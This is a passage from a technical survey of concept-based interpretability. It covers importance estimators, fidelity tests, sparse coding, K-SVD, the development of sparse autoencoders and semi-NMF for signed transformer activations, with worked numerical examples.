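When h is linear there are no interactions, but a different problem appears. Take a photograph of a St Bernard and a cat in the snow, with these values at the penultimate layer and a constant term of zero:

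| Concept | Code | Slope | Contribution to "St Bernard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog's face | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| cat | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| snow | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |

The score is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. A uniform random number between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the three concepts produce variances of 9/12, 4/12 and 1/12. Their Sobol indices are therefore 9/14, 4/14 and 1/14.

Squaring the contributions removes their signs, so the cat ranks second, above the snow, even though it lowers the St Bernard score. The ranking correctly measures how strongly the score responds to each concept, but a person who reads it as a list of evidence for "St Bernard" will wrongly conclude that the cat supports that label.

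### Testing a ranking

Fel and colleagues adapt three tests from pixel attribution, including concept deletion and concept insertion. In deletion, they set the concepts' codes to zero one at a time, starting with the most important concept, and record the class score after each change. In insertion, they restore the codes in the same order and again record the score. A good ranking gives a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve. Bhusal and colleagues later ran both tests on FACE.

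The correlation test, called C-μFidelity, removes random sets of m concepts and compares the summed importance of each set with the resulting fall in the score. A perfect method has a correlation of 1.

The example shows how the estimators do on these tests. The correlations in the table are for removing one concept at a time.

| Estimator | Face, cat, snow | Score during deletion | Correlation |
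|---|---|---|---|
| Directional derivative | 1, −2, 4 | 2, 1, −2, 0 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion | 3, −2, 1 | 2, −1, −2, 0 | 1 |
| RISE | 2.5, 0, 1.5 | 2, −1, −2, 0 | 1 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.64, 0.29, 0.07 | 2, −1, 1, 0 | 0.52 |

The best deletion order is face, snow, cat, with contributions of 3, 1 and −2. Ranking by Sobol indices places the cat too early, and deleting it raises the score again. Ranking by the directional derivative places the snow first because its slope is steep, although the photograph contains very little snow.

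Fel and colleagues compared Sobol indices with TCAV scores on over 100,000 ImageNet photographs, using concepts that CRAFT extracted from a ResNet-50. Ranking the concepts by Sobol index produced steeper deletion and insertion curves than ranking them by TCAV score. Sobol indices also did better when they repeated the comparison with concepts from PCA, ICA and one other factorization method, running each test with five random seeds.

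That is good evidence against ranking by slope, but it doesn't show that noisy gradients were the cause. At the penultimate layer, the slope is constant and has no noise, yet Sobol indices can still perform better there because they account for the size of the code. Comparing Sobol indices with gradient times input would have separated the two explanations.

### When the best ranking is known

Fel and colleagues made a broader comparison in *A Holistic Approach*, testing eight importance estimators at four depths of a ResNet-50 on ten ImageNet classes. On all three tests, the estimates were generally more faithful at later layers.

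They also proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are optimal on all three tests at the penultimate layer. The proof for deletion and insertion uses matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics, but the idea is simple. After inserting some concepts, the score is

y = b + (sum of their contributions)

For any number of concepts, choosing those with the largest contributions gives the highest possible score, and deleting them gives the lowest. Any estimator that ranks the contributions correctly is therefore optimal in both cases. For the correlation test, the importance must also be an increasing linear function of the contribution, which is true of all four methods.

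Sobol indices are not always optimal for deletion and insertion, as the cat example shows. But they are optimal if every contribution is positive or zero, because squaring then doesn't change the order of the contributions. With a dictionary fitted to one class, most of the large contributions to that class's score may well be positive, so the choice between Sobol indices and integrated gradients may often matter little.

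Elaborate estimators are unnecessary at the penultimate layer because, by the theorems, one multiplication per concept gives its exact contribution. SmoothGrad, which averages the slope after adding noise to the codes, returns the original slope. VarGrad, which takes the variance of those slopes, gives zero for every concept.

The theorems don't apply to earlier layers because the effect of a concept there can depend on which others are present. Suppose the later layers compute u_1 + 3u_2u_3 and all three codes are 1. The best single concept to insert is the first, which gives a score of 1, but the best pair is the second and third, which gives 3. No ranking is therefore optimal at both steps, whatever estimator produced it.

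One way to avoid this problem is to build a network in which each concept's contribution to the output can be computed exactly at every layer. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used B-cos layers for this. In their deletion test, ranking concepts by these contributions worked better than ranking them by saliency or Sobol indices, even at early layers.

### One photograph and a whole class

The contributions above explain a single photograph. ICE and CRAFT mainly report importance for a whole class, which hides differences between the photographs in it. For example, a concept that adds 2 to the score in half the photographs and subtracts 2 in the other half has an average contribution of zero.

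Fel and colleagues therefore summarize local importance in two ways. A concept's prevalence is the share of images in which it is the most important concept, and its reliability is the network's accuracy on those images.

They also draw a "strategic cluster graph". Each image has a list of k importance scores, and UMAP reduces these lists to two dimensions, placing images with similar lists close together. Two images can therefore be neighbours because the same concepts drove their class scores, even if their activations differ. For "espresso", the clusters corresponded to foam, latte art, transparent cups, the cup's handle and the coffee.

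For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the samples. The other concepts were a wedge shape, green objects hanging on a tree, and a "pile of round, yellow objects". When the pile was the most important concept, the network was right only 40% of the time. The graph also helps explain particular mistakes. The network classified an orange as a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof as a lemon because it was wedge-shaped.

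Low reliability doesn't prove that the concept causes the errors. Photographs of piles may be hard for another reason, such as showing several kinds of fruit. Since peel texture is the top concept in 90% of the samples, the 40% figure must come from a small share of them. Prevalence also counts only the top concept, so a concept that always comes a close second has a prevalence of zero.

### Why one class and not another

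Peel texture explains why the orange has a high lemon score, but it probably raises the orange score as well. To explain the mistake, the analyst has to know which concepts favour "lemon" over "orange". Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, apply integrated gradients to the difference between two class scores. At the penultimate layer, the importance of concept i for class a over class b reduces to

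φ_i = u_i (w_a · v_i) − u_i (w_b · v_i)

A concept that adds 5 to the beagle score and 4 to the foxhound score is very important for "beagle", but it contributes only 1 to the difference between the two scores. A negative result means the concept favours the foxhound. Visser and colleagues rejected Sobol indices for this purpose because those indices are never negative. For a whole class, they report both the average and the average absolute value, so effects that cancel out in the average remain visible.

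One experiment fitted ten NMF concepts to each class in a ResNet-50. Several beagle concepts raised the scores of both the beagle and the English foxhound, which the network often confuses. One beagle concept clearly favoured the foxhound. More of the concepts favoured the beagle when it was compared with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with the beagle less often. This could partly explain why beagles are harder to tell from foxhounds than from ridgebacks.

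Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two highest-ranked concepts shifted the difference between the two classes' scores more than removing two random concepts did. The method also improved on ordinary class importance, especially for concepts that favoured the other class, where an unsigned score should do worst.

Even these concepts were not specific to the pair. Removing the top two concepts for beagle and foxhound also changed how strongly the network favoured dogs in general over other classes. Visser and colleagues found that this side effect was relatively smaller when the two classes being compared were less similar.

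### Does a zero code remove the concept?

Deletion, occlusion and Sobol indices all assume that lowering a code towards zero removes the concept and nothing else. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) object that it is unclear what value represents the absence of a concept, and that the altered activations may be unlike any the network produces for real images. The later layers can respond unpredictably to such activations, so a change in the score may not be caused by removing the concept.

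The first objection is more serious for some factorizations than for others. With NMF, a code of zero means that the concept adds nothing. PCA and ICA centre the activations, so a code of zero means an average amount of the concept. Deletion curves for NMF and PCA concepts therefore measure somewhat different things, even when the procedure is the same.

The second objection is strong at earlier layers but much weaker at the penultimate layer, the only one Kumar and Ahuja study. The map from that layer to the score is linear, so it behaves predictably for any activation, and the change in the score exactly equals the concept's contribution. The altered activation still may not match any real photograph.

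Visser and colleagues also remove concepts directly from the original activations by subtracting the activation's projection onto the concept vector, which avoids the reconstruction error. But concept vectors from NMF overlap, so this can also remove part of the other concepts. Removing "dog" (2, 1, 0) from "dog on lawn" (2, 2, 2) leaves (−0.4, 0.8, 2), which a ReLU could not output because it has a negative entry. Setting the code for "dog" to zero instead leaves the correct vector for "lawn", (0, 1, 2).

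Removing concepts from the pixels has similar problems. Graziani and colleagues covered the image regions where a concept was strong, and acknowledged that the prediction could change either because the concept was missing or because the covered image looked unnatural.

One alternative is to replace an activation with its value from another real input. *Beyond Importance* (2026) does this for groups of components in transformers and estimates Sobol-style indices from the swaps. Each swapped value occurs in real data, though the combination may not. The ideal index assumes that the groups vary independently, and the paper's error bound includes a term for how far real activations depart from independence. CRAFT's random masks vary each concept independently, so its indices are mathematically valid, but the masks can scale down the concept for a dog's head while leaving the one for its ears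 at full strength.

Instead of deleting concepts, Kumar and Ahuja multiply each concept's amount by its importance, add up the products for each class, and compare the totals with the network's actual scores. To check this measure, they built a perfect explanation from the classifier's own weights and replaced the importance scores with random numbers. The rank correlation between predicted and actual class scores fell from 1.00 to 0.13. ICE's fidelity test still gave a perfect result because it doesn't use the importance scores.

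Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods with five concepts per class on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise objects. The average share of probability assigned to the wrong classes, compared with the network's own output, was about 20% for a sparse autoencoder, 63% for ICE and 88% for CRAFT. As they point out, much of the error may come from using each class's dictionary on photographs of other classes. CRAFT has a further disadvantage if they used its Sobol indices as the weights, as their definition implies. A Sobol index is a share of variance, which has no sign and isn't in the units of the class score, so it isn't suitable as a weight in such a sum. The result is a good reason not to use Sobol indices to calculate a prediction, but it is weak evidence that CRAFT ranks concepts badly.

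### The same score with a different dictionary

A concept's contribution to a score depends on the dictionary, even when the contribution is computed exactly. In the earlier example of a non-unique factorization, the dog photograph had activations (2, 1, 1), and two NMF dictionaries reproduced it exactly. Suppose the score for the class "lawn" is the activation of unit 3, which is 1. If the dictionary is (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), the whole score comes from the dog vector, (2, 1, 1). The whole score comes instead from (0, 0.5, 1.5), which an analyst would probably label "lawn", if the dictionary is (1.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1.5). Both explanations add up to the correct score and would pass every test above.

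The number of concepts, k, also affects their measured importance. If a larger k splits the dog's face into two vectors that contribute 1.5 each, their sum is still 3. But the squared contributions of the four concepts are now 2.25, 2.25, 4 and 1, so the cat has the highest Sobol index, at 42%. The two halves of the face have 24% each, and together they account for 47% of the variance instead of 64%. Because the ranking can change like this even when the network and photograph stay the same, an analyst should look for near-duplicates and measure their effect together before ranking concepts.

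## Sparse coding and the step to sparse autoencoders

ICE, CRAFT and FACE describe a layer with hundreds or thousands of channels using at most 50 concepts per class. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the layer represents more features than it has channels, and only an overcomplete dictionary (k > p) can give each feature its own concept vector. Sparse coding can fit such a dictionary because it represents each input with only a few of the concept vectors.

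Olshausen and Field made sparse coding well known in 1996 with *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images*. They wanted to explain why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at particular positions and angles. They cut patches of 16 × 16 pixels from photographs of nature and fitted 192 vectors to them, with a penalty on codes that used many vectors. Most of the vectors became short edges, much like the patterns that excite the cells. PCA on such patches, by contrast, gives patterns that spread over the whole patch. Sparse coding also allows more vectors than pixels, a case they studied in a second paper a year later.

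### Why an overcomplete dictionary needs a sparse code

When k is at least p, a low reconstruction error alone is not evidence of meaningful concepts, because the dictionary can just copy the individual units. When k is greater than p, even a fixed dictionary usually allows infinitely many codes that reconstruct the same activation exactly.

Suppose a layer of three units has four concept vectors:

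- fur: (1, 0, 0)
- grass: (0, 1, 0)
- water: (0, 0, 1)
- snow: (0, 0.6, 0.8)

A photograph of a dog in the snow gives the activation (2, 3, 4). For any number t, the code with 2 of fur, 3 − 0.6t of grass, 4 − 0.8t of water and t of snow reproduces this activation exactly. At t = 0, the code uses fur, grass and water, and its entries add up to 9. At t = 5, grass and water are both zero, leaving 2 of fur and 5 of snow, which add up to 7. This is the smallest total of absolute values for any t, so a small penalty on that total selects the code with two concepts.

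The penalty also makes the remaining entries too small. For snow alone with strength 5, the best code minimizes (5 − u)² + λu, which gives u = 5 − λ/2 instead of 5. Limiting the number of non-zero entries avoids this shrinkage but makes the search much harder. There are more than 10⁵³ ways to choose 20 vectors from a dictionary of 4,096, and finding the best choice is NP-hard in general.

### One round of K-SVD

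Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) replaces the full search with a greedy one. It first picks the concept vector whose dot product with the activation is largest in absolute value. After each pick, it refits the codes of all the chosen vectors by least squares and subtracts their combined contribution from the activation. It then picks the vector that best matches what is left, and stops once it has picked as many vectors as the limit allows.

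K-SVD (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) alternates this step with updating the dictionary. As an example of one round, suppose the dictionary has the right vectors for fur, grass and water but a wrong guess for snow, (0, 0.8, 0.6). The data are two photographs of dogs in the snow, (2, 3, 4) and (3, 6, 8), and each photograph can use at most two concepts.

For the first photograph, the dot products with fur, grass, water and snow are 2, 3, 4 and 4.8. OMP picks snow and subtracts 4.8 × (0, 0.8, 0.6), which leaves (2, −0.84, 1.12). Fur best matches the remainder, with a dot product of 2. Refitting changes neither code because the snow and fur vectors are perpendicular. The same steps give the second photograph 9.6 of snow and 3 of fur. The total squared error is 9.8.

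The dictionary step then improves one vector at a time. For snow, K-SVD takes only the rows that use it and removes the contributions of the other concepts, which leaves (0, 3, 4) and (0, 6, 8). The first component of an SVD, without centring, is the single vector that best fits these rows, here (0, 0.6, 0.8) with codes of 5 and 10. This updates both the vector for snow and its codes. The vector is now correct, and the error is zero.

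The algorithm needs many rounds on real data, and it can stop at a poor local minimum, as NMF can. Some dictionary vectors also stop being used. The usual fix is to replace each one with a row of the data that the dictionary fits badly, and sparse autoencoder training uses a very similar fix.

### When the true dictionary can be recovered

Sparse coding can report the wrong concepts in this example. A photograph of a lawn beside a lake, with grass at strength 3 and water at strength 4, has the activation (0, 3, 4). Snow at strength 5 has exactly the same activation, and sparse coding would report snow because that takes only one concept. No algorithm could distinguish the two cases from the activations alone. Grass, water and snow are linearly dependent, so the spark of this dictionary is 3. The uniqueness result that Squires and Ravikumar use therefore covers only inputs with a single concept.

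A code can also be unique and still be hard to find. A standard guarantee for OMP uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different concept vectors. If the dictionary is known and there is no noise, OMP finds every code with s concepts as long as

s < ½(1 + 1/μ)

Choosing the exact code with the smallest sum of absolute values succeeds under the same condition. The condition is very strict because it has to guarantee success for even the worst combination of concepts. Any 4,096 vectors in 512 dimensions include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.041, so the guarantee can never cover more than 12 concepts per input, whereas the spark condition could allow up to 256. Both methods often succeed even when the condition is far from met, but then success is not guaranteed.

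Superposition depends on sparse features, so an overcomplete dictionary with sparse codes suits it well. Learning the dictionary from data also requires varied inputs, because no algorithm can separate two concepts that always occur in the same proportion.

### Word vectors and BERT

Researchers applied these methods to learned representations of language well before anyone used them to study superposition in language models. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues turned ordinary 300-dimensional word vectors into 3,000-dimensional ones in which more than 90% of the entries were zero. The new vectors did better on average in standard language tasks, and people found it easier to spot a word that didn't belong among the top words of a dimension.

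Arora, Li and colleagues came closer to the later work in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2018). They argued that an ambiguous word's vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate meanings would have. To test this, they merged two unrelated words into one artificial word throughout the training text, and the resulting vector was close to a combination of the original two words' vectors. They then ran K-SVD on 300-dimensional word vectors, using a dictionary of about 2,000 vectors and at most five of them for each word. This split the word "tie" into meanings such as clothing and a drawn match.

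These studies give each word only one vector, but in a language model like BERT, a word's activations depend on its context. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) fitted one overcomplete dictionary with non-negative sparse codes to BERT's activations at all layers together. Dictionary vectors that were most active in early layers tended to separate the meanings of a word, those in middle layers responded to patterns within a sentence, and some in later layers responded to patterns over longer passages. One of the researchers was Olshausen, who had also worked on the 1996 study of image patches.

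### The first autoencoders aimed at superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* proposed dictionary learning as one way to find features hidden by superposition. Three months later, in December 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture tried a particularly simple version in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. The researchers wanted to know whether an autoencoder with a penalty on its codes would find the true vectors or just another set with a low error.

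The researchers built artificial activations from features they already knew. They drew twice as many random vectors as there were dimensions to serve as the true features, and combined a few at a time to make each activation. Some features were much more common than others, and some tended to appear together, as the researchers expected of real features. To score a learned dictionary, they found the highest cosine similarity between each true vector and any learned vector, then averaged these values. A score of 1 means that every true vector has an exact match.

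With a dictionary of the correct size, the autoencoder recovered the true vectors almost completely over a wide range of penalties, roughly from 0.03 to 0.3. A dictionary up to eight times too large also worked but needed a stronger penalty. If the penalty was too weak, the autoencoder could reconstruct the activations well and still miss the true vectors, so the reconstruction error could not show whether the method had worked.

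Learned vectors that are not the best match for any true vector do not affect the score. A dictionary could therefore score 1 even if it contained many meaningless vectors alongside all the true ones. An analyst looking through a real network's dictionary would have to deal with both kinds.

Nobody knows the true vectors for real activations, so Conjecture's researchers looked for other signs of a good fit. One was the number of dead concepts, which never become active. In the artificial data, these began to appear when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. Another sign was a range of penalties over which the error barely changed. The researchers also compared dictionaries of different sizes and took agreement as evidence that the vectors were correct, because dictionaries can be wrong in many different ways. This evidence is limited, since two dictionaries can share a mistake.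 In the three-row example, adding a concept for "dog on lawn" lowered the penalty, and it would do so in every run with room for that vector.

The results for a small language model with six layers differed so much from those for the artificial data that the researchers drew no conclusion from them. A brief follow-up with a far smaller model, whose middle layers had 64 units, gave curves more like those for the artificial data. The main result is thus that the method can work if activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, but this does not establish that they are.

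### What a sparse autoencoder changes

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method at a much larger scale. They studied a language model with a single layer, whose multilayer perceptron has 512 units. One unit responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. With a and u written as columns, their sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes

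u = ReLU(W(a − b) + c)

â = Vu + b

Here W is the encoder's k × p weight matrix, V is the dictionary with columns of length 1, and b and c are lists of learned constants. Training minimizes the average over all inputs of

‖a − â‖² + λ(u_1 + u_2 + … + u_k)

ReLU already makes the codes non-negative, so the sparsity penalty doesn't need absolute values. The objective is then the same as in sparse coding, apart from constants, but the encoder replaces the separate optimization for each input, and training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together. Each concept therefore has two lists of weights, a row of W used to detect it and a column of V used to reconstruct the activations.

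The encoder also removes the need to store U. The training data had 8 billion rows, so with 4,096 concepts the full U would have about 33 trillion entries. The SAE stores only W, V and the constants, about 4.2 million numbers, and recomputes codes when needed. Basic OMP would repeat roughly the encoder's whole computation for each concept it picks, so coding an input with 20 concepts would take at least 20 times as long.

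An SAE can process so many rows and fit so many concepts that one dictionary can cover all the inputs. A single vector can then represent fur, whereas ICE and CRAFT, which build a separate dictionary for each class, may have one fur vector for beagles and another for foxhounds. However, a person has to go through thousands of vectors in the shared dictionary, most of which are irrelevant to any particular decision.

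Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 concepts and examined one with 4,096 closely. They found concepts that each responded to one recognisable thing, such as text in Arabic script, and affected the model's output as that meaning would suggest. No single unit matched these concepts. The dictionary is fitted only to the activations, so a concept's effect on the output is a separate check on its meaning. This check is less independent for FACE, which includes the model's predictions in its objective.

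Training on more data mattered a lot. It made the concepts seem sharper and easier to interpret, although this was a subjective judgement. Many concepts also went dead during training, and reviving them was important. Bricken and colleagues did this by resetting the concepts' encoder weights to match inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. They looked for a single number that would measure how well training was going, as the test loss does for most networks, but didn't find a satisfactory one.

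They had first tried to avoid the problem by training networks without superposition, but the units were still polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time. A small calculation shows why. Suppose four features, A to D, are equally common, each predicts a different next word, and the model has one unit that is either on or off. If the unit responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the mixed unit, which is a strong reason to separate features after training instead of trying to train a network that keeps them apart.

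### Influence or parallel discovery

Apart from its constant terms, the SAE's decoder has the same form, UVᵀ, as the factorization that Collins and colleagues fitted to activations in 2018. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their decomposition isn't new and describe it as the ordinary linear factorization of dictionary learning. It is much harder to show that the work on image classifiers led to SAEs.

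CRAFT appeared in November 2022, a month before the first autoencoder results, and already called its matrix of concept vectors a dictionary. The first version of the paper by Fel and colleagues doesn't connect its factorization to superposition or cite *Toy Models of Superposition*, though a later version does cite it. Non-negativity tends to make CRAFT's codes sparse, but the analyst has no setting to control how sparse they are. Its dictionary is also far from overcomplete, with 25 concepts for 2,048 channels.

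*A Holistic Approach* (Fel and colleagues, June 2023) makes the connection explicit. It argues that NMF has an advantage because its concept vectors need not be perpendicular, which accommodates superposition. But it describes superposition only as units contributing to several concepts at once, which a rotation also produces, and its dictionaries are too small to hold all the features of a layer in superposition.

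The June 2023 version of the framework lists only k-means, PCA and NMF. A later version added the fourth row, for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and cites *Towards Monosemanticity*, published in October 2023, so the framework did not predict SAEs. The only influence that the citations establish between the two lines of work runs from language models to image classifiers.

Conjecture's report instead cites Olshausen and Field and other work on sparse coding as the background to SAEs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* traces SAEs to sparse coding and dictionary learning from 1996 onwards, and its references include notes on sparse autoencoders from 2011. The studies of word vectors and BERT are much better candidates for forerunners of SAEs than CRAFT is, because they already used overcomplete dictionaries, sparse codes and one dictionary for all inputs.

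The lack of citations doesn't rule out influence, though. Chris Olah and Shan Carter worked on both *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which applied NMF to activations in 2018, and *Towards Monosemanticity*. So the group behind the later paper knew that factorizing activations could give readable results, whether or not this shaped its choice of method.

Even the two early SAE projects were only partly independent. Both groups started from *Toy Models of Superposition*, and they were in contact. Bricken and colleagues write that others "independently investigated" the approach in response to *Toy Models*, in work that led to a paper by Cunningham and colleagues. But Conjecture's report thanks Trenton Bricken for comments, and *Towards Monosemanticity* describes its autoencoder as similar to the report's. The work on image classifiers, by contrast, seems to have developed in parallel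 from the same older mathematics.

### The cost of a single pass

The encoder saves a great deal of computation, but it can't always find the right code. Suppose red, green and blue are represented by vectors of equal length, 120 degrees apart in a plane, and at most two colours appear at once. The encoder computes the amount of red in an activation a as ReLU(w·a + c). It must output 1 for red alone at strength 1, and still output 1 when either green or blue is added. Neither addition may change the result, so w·green and w·blue must both be zero. The three vectors add up to zero, so w·red must also be zero. The constant c is then 1, and the encoder outputs 1 for red even when a picture contains only green.

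If the encoder instead uses each colour's own vector as its weights, the interference described earlier halves red and green when both have strength 1. Choosing the non-negative code with the smallest total recovers both strengths exactly, which this encoder cannot do.

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt prove more generally that a linear map followed by a simple non-linear function can't compute the best sparse codes, even when other methods can find them. They call the difference between the encoder's codes and the best ones the amortisation gap, because the encoder "amortises" optimization by learning one function for all inputs instead of solving for each input separately. In their experiments, more powerful encoders recovered the codes much more accurately with a small increase in computation. On activations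 from a language model, these encoders also produced concepts that were easier to interpret.

Bricken and colleagues had given the weakness of the SAE's encoder as a reason to prefer it. They had tried several classical algorithms and worried that these were "too strong" and might recover features the model itself can't access, since a network doesn't solve an NP-hard problem between two layers. The encoder resembles the model's layers, so a feature it can detect is probably one the model can use.

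This is a reasonable concern, but a single pass is too strict a test of what a network can use. The exact amount of red in the example is the largest of zero and two different weighted sums of the activations, which two layers of ReLU units can compute. A network with many layers could therefore use a feature that a one-pass encoder misses. SAE training also doesn't ensure that the model uses any of the features the encoder finds. The choice of encoder can't show which features the model uses, so with either method an analyst has to test each concept's effect on the output.

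### The return of classical algorithms

In 2025 several groups reintroduced the optimization. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues replaced the encoder with matching pursuit, which works like OMP without the refitting. Each step picks a concept, subtracts its contribution and passes the remainder to the next step. With red and green both at strength 1, and only positive matches allowed, the first step finds 0.5 of red and the second finds 0.75 of green. The third adds 0.375 of red, and with more steps both totals approach 1. Training adjusts the dictionary through all the steps.

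The researchers were mainly interested in hierarchies of concepts. If "beagle" is a kind of "dog", the two vectors may overlap with those of other concepts in ways that a flat encoder handles badly. Matching pursuit can account for the general concept first and then search the remainder for the specific one. On artificial hierarchical data, it recovered concepts that ordinary SAEs missed. In a model trained on both images and text, it also found concepts shared by both, whereas standard SAEs tend to find separate concepts for each. One of the researchers was Thomas Fel, who had led the work on CRAFT, so the two lines of work had merged by this point.

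A more direct test of how much the encoder limits SAEs is to run the classical algorithm at full scale. *DB-KSVD* (2025), by Valentin, Katz and colleagues, introduces double-batch K-SVD, a version of K-SVD that can handle millions of rows with thousands of dimensions. When fitted to activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B, it was competitive with established SAEs on six measures from a public benchmark, but not clearly better. The researchers conclude that SAEs already find good dictionaries.

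This result and the amortisation gap come from different kinds of measurement, so they need not conflict. O'Neill and colleagues used artificial data, where they could compare the codes with the true ones, while a benchmark on a real model has no true codes to compare with. The gap may be small in practice, perhaps because most concepts that are active together in a real model interfere much less than three colours in a plane. Or it may be real, and the six measures may not detect it. The choice of algorithm is unlikely to be the main obstacle to better concepts, since two very different algorithms performed about equally well.

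Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed went further in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations* (2025) and built the dictionary without training it. Their algorithm starts with a small set of real activations, goes through new ones in turn, and adds each one that matching pursuit can't reconstruct well from the current dictionary. This took about 1% of the time and data that an SAE needs, and the researchers could build dictionaries for a model with 405 billion parameters on a single consumer graphics card. The reconstructions were about as good as those of SAEs for some models, but generally worse.

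Each vector in such a dictionary belongs to a known word in a known text. This makes it easy to compare models, because the analyst can run a second model on the same text to get the matching vector. But an activation contains everything the model represents at that word, so the approach has the same weakness as the NMF algorithms that look for pure rows. If "dog" never appears without "lawn", the dictionary can only contain the two together, while K-SVD or an SAE could in principle place a vector where no single activation lies.

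## Factorizing the signed activations of transformers

K-SVD and sparse autoencoders accept activations of either sign because they don't restrict the signs in the dictionary. NMF, the method behind DFF, ICE and CRAFT, requires every entry of U and V to be nonnegative, so the closest UVᵀ can come to an entry of −1 in A is 0. This doesn't matter after a ReLU, whose outputs are never negative, but transformers produce negative numbers almost everywhere. Each block adds its output, which can have either sign, to the residual stream. Inside the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), many language models use functions that dip slightly below zero, or multiply each unit's output by a second, signed number.

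### Ways around the minus signs

Suppose that unit 2 of a three-unit layer goes down when there is a dog in the input and up when there is a lawn:

- dog: (2, −1, 0)
- lawn: (0, 1, 2)
- dog on lawn: (2, 0, 2)

The third row is the sum of the other two, so two concept vectors should be enough. The analyst could clip the activations by setting negative entries to zero, or split each unit into two columns, one for its positive part and one for the size of its negative part. The analyst could also shift the activations by adding a constant to each unit, here 1 to unit 2, so that nothing is negative. Semi-NMF, which Ding, Li and Jordan proposed, leaves the activations unchanged and requires only the codes to be non-negative.

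| Method | Dog | Lawn | Dog on lawn | Concepts needed for an exact fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 2) | (2, 0, 2) | 3 |
| Splitting unit 2 | (2, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 0, 2) | 3 |
| Shifting | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 2) | (2, 1, 2) | 3 |
| Semi-NMF | (2, −1, 0) | (0, 1, 2) | (2, 0, 2) | 2 |

After clipping, splitting or shifting, "dog on lawn" is no longer the sum of the dog and lawn activations, so it needs its own vector. Clipping also discards the dog's −1, which leaves a reconstruction error of 24% even if NMF fits the clipped rows perfectly. Clipping does no harm if the network has a ReLU at that point, because later layers never receive the negative values. Choosing a layer after a ReLU is therefore the safest solution, but many transformers don't have a ReLU.

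Splitting loses no information, since subtracting one column from the other recovers the unit's original activations. Splitting would need only two concepts if dogs and lawns never pushed the same unit in opposite directions. A drawback of shifting is that the constant depends on the most negative value in the sample, so the few tokens with extreme activations, which caused trouble for FastICA in GPT-2, can determine the constant for all the others.

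### The updates for semi-NMF

The problem is to minimize ‖A − UVᵀ‖² over any V and any non-negative U. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, apply it to language models. In the present notation, they alternate between

V ← AᵀU (UᵀU + εI)⁻¹

U ← U × √( ([AV]₊ + U[VᵀV]₋) / ([AV]₋ + U[VᵀV]₊) )

where ×, / and the square root work entry by entry. [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of X and sets the rest to zero, and [X]₋ does the same for −X. The first update is ordinary least squares, with a small constant ε to keep the inverse stable. The second resembles Lee and Seung's multiplicative rule, but it sorts the terms by sign so that the ratio is never negative.

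For example, if V is fixed at "dog" and "lawn" and the dog's code starts at (1, 1), the squared error is 5. The dot products of the dog's row with the two vectors are 5 and −1, so the numerators are 6 and 1, and the denominators are 5 and 6. Multiplying each code entry by the square root of its ratio gives (1.10, 0.41) and reduces the squared error to 0.80. A code entry that starts at zero stays at zero, as with Lee and Seung's rule. *A Globally Optimal Analytic Solution for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2025) notes that semi-NMF is NP-hard, like NMF, and that alternating updates like these don't guarantee the best answer.

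### What is lost when concepts can cancel

Semi-NMF loses the information that zeros carry in NMF. For example, unit 2 is zero for "dog on lawn" although both concepts use it, because their values of −1 and 1 cancel.

The dictionary also stops being unique. For any positive number t,

u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2 = u_1 (v_1 − t v_2) + (u_2 + t u_1) v_2

The codes on the right are non-negative whenever those on the left are, so an exact semi-NMF with two or more concepts always has infinitely many alternatives. With t = 1, "dog" becomes (2, −2, −2), or "dog rather than lawn". This kind of contrast made PCA hard to read.

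Requiring non-negative codes may not increase the error. If the best rank-k reconstructions from an uncentred SVD all lie strictly on one side of a hyperplane through the origin, a wide enough cone contains them, and semi-NMF can match the SVD's error. Activations with a large component in common are likely to meet this condition. The constraint then has very little effect on which concepts are found, and the result depends on whatever else the analyst adds.

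Sparsity can help, either in the concept vectors or in the codes. If each concept vector may use at most two units, "dog" and "lawn" are the only exact answer in the example, up to order and scale, because (2, −2, −2) uses three. Penalizing the codes also favors "dog" and "lawn", because with all vectors scaled to length 1, their codes add up to 8.9, compared with 15.9 for the alternative.

### COCKATIEL and an added ReLU

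In *COCKATIEL*, the first adaptation of CRAFT to text, Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem by changing the network. They took text classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa, added a ReLU inside the small network that turns RoBERTa's output into a class, fine-tuned the model, and ran ordinary NMF on the non-negative activations. The method therefore explains a classifier modified for the purpose, though the modified classifier still reached 95.2% accuracy on one task.

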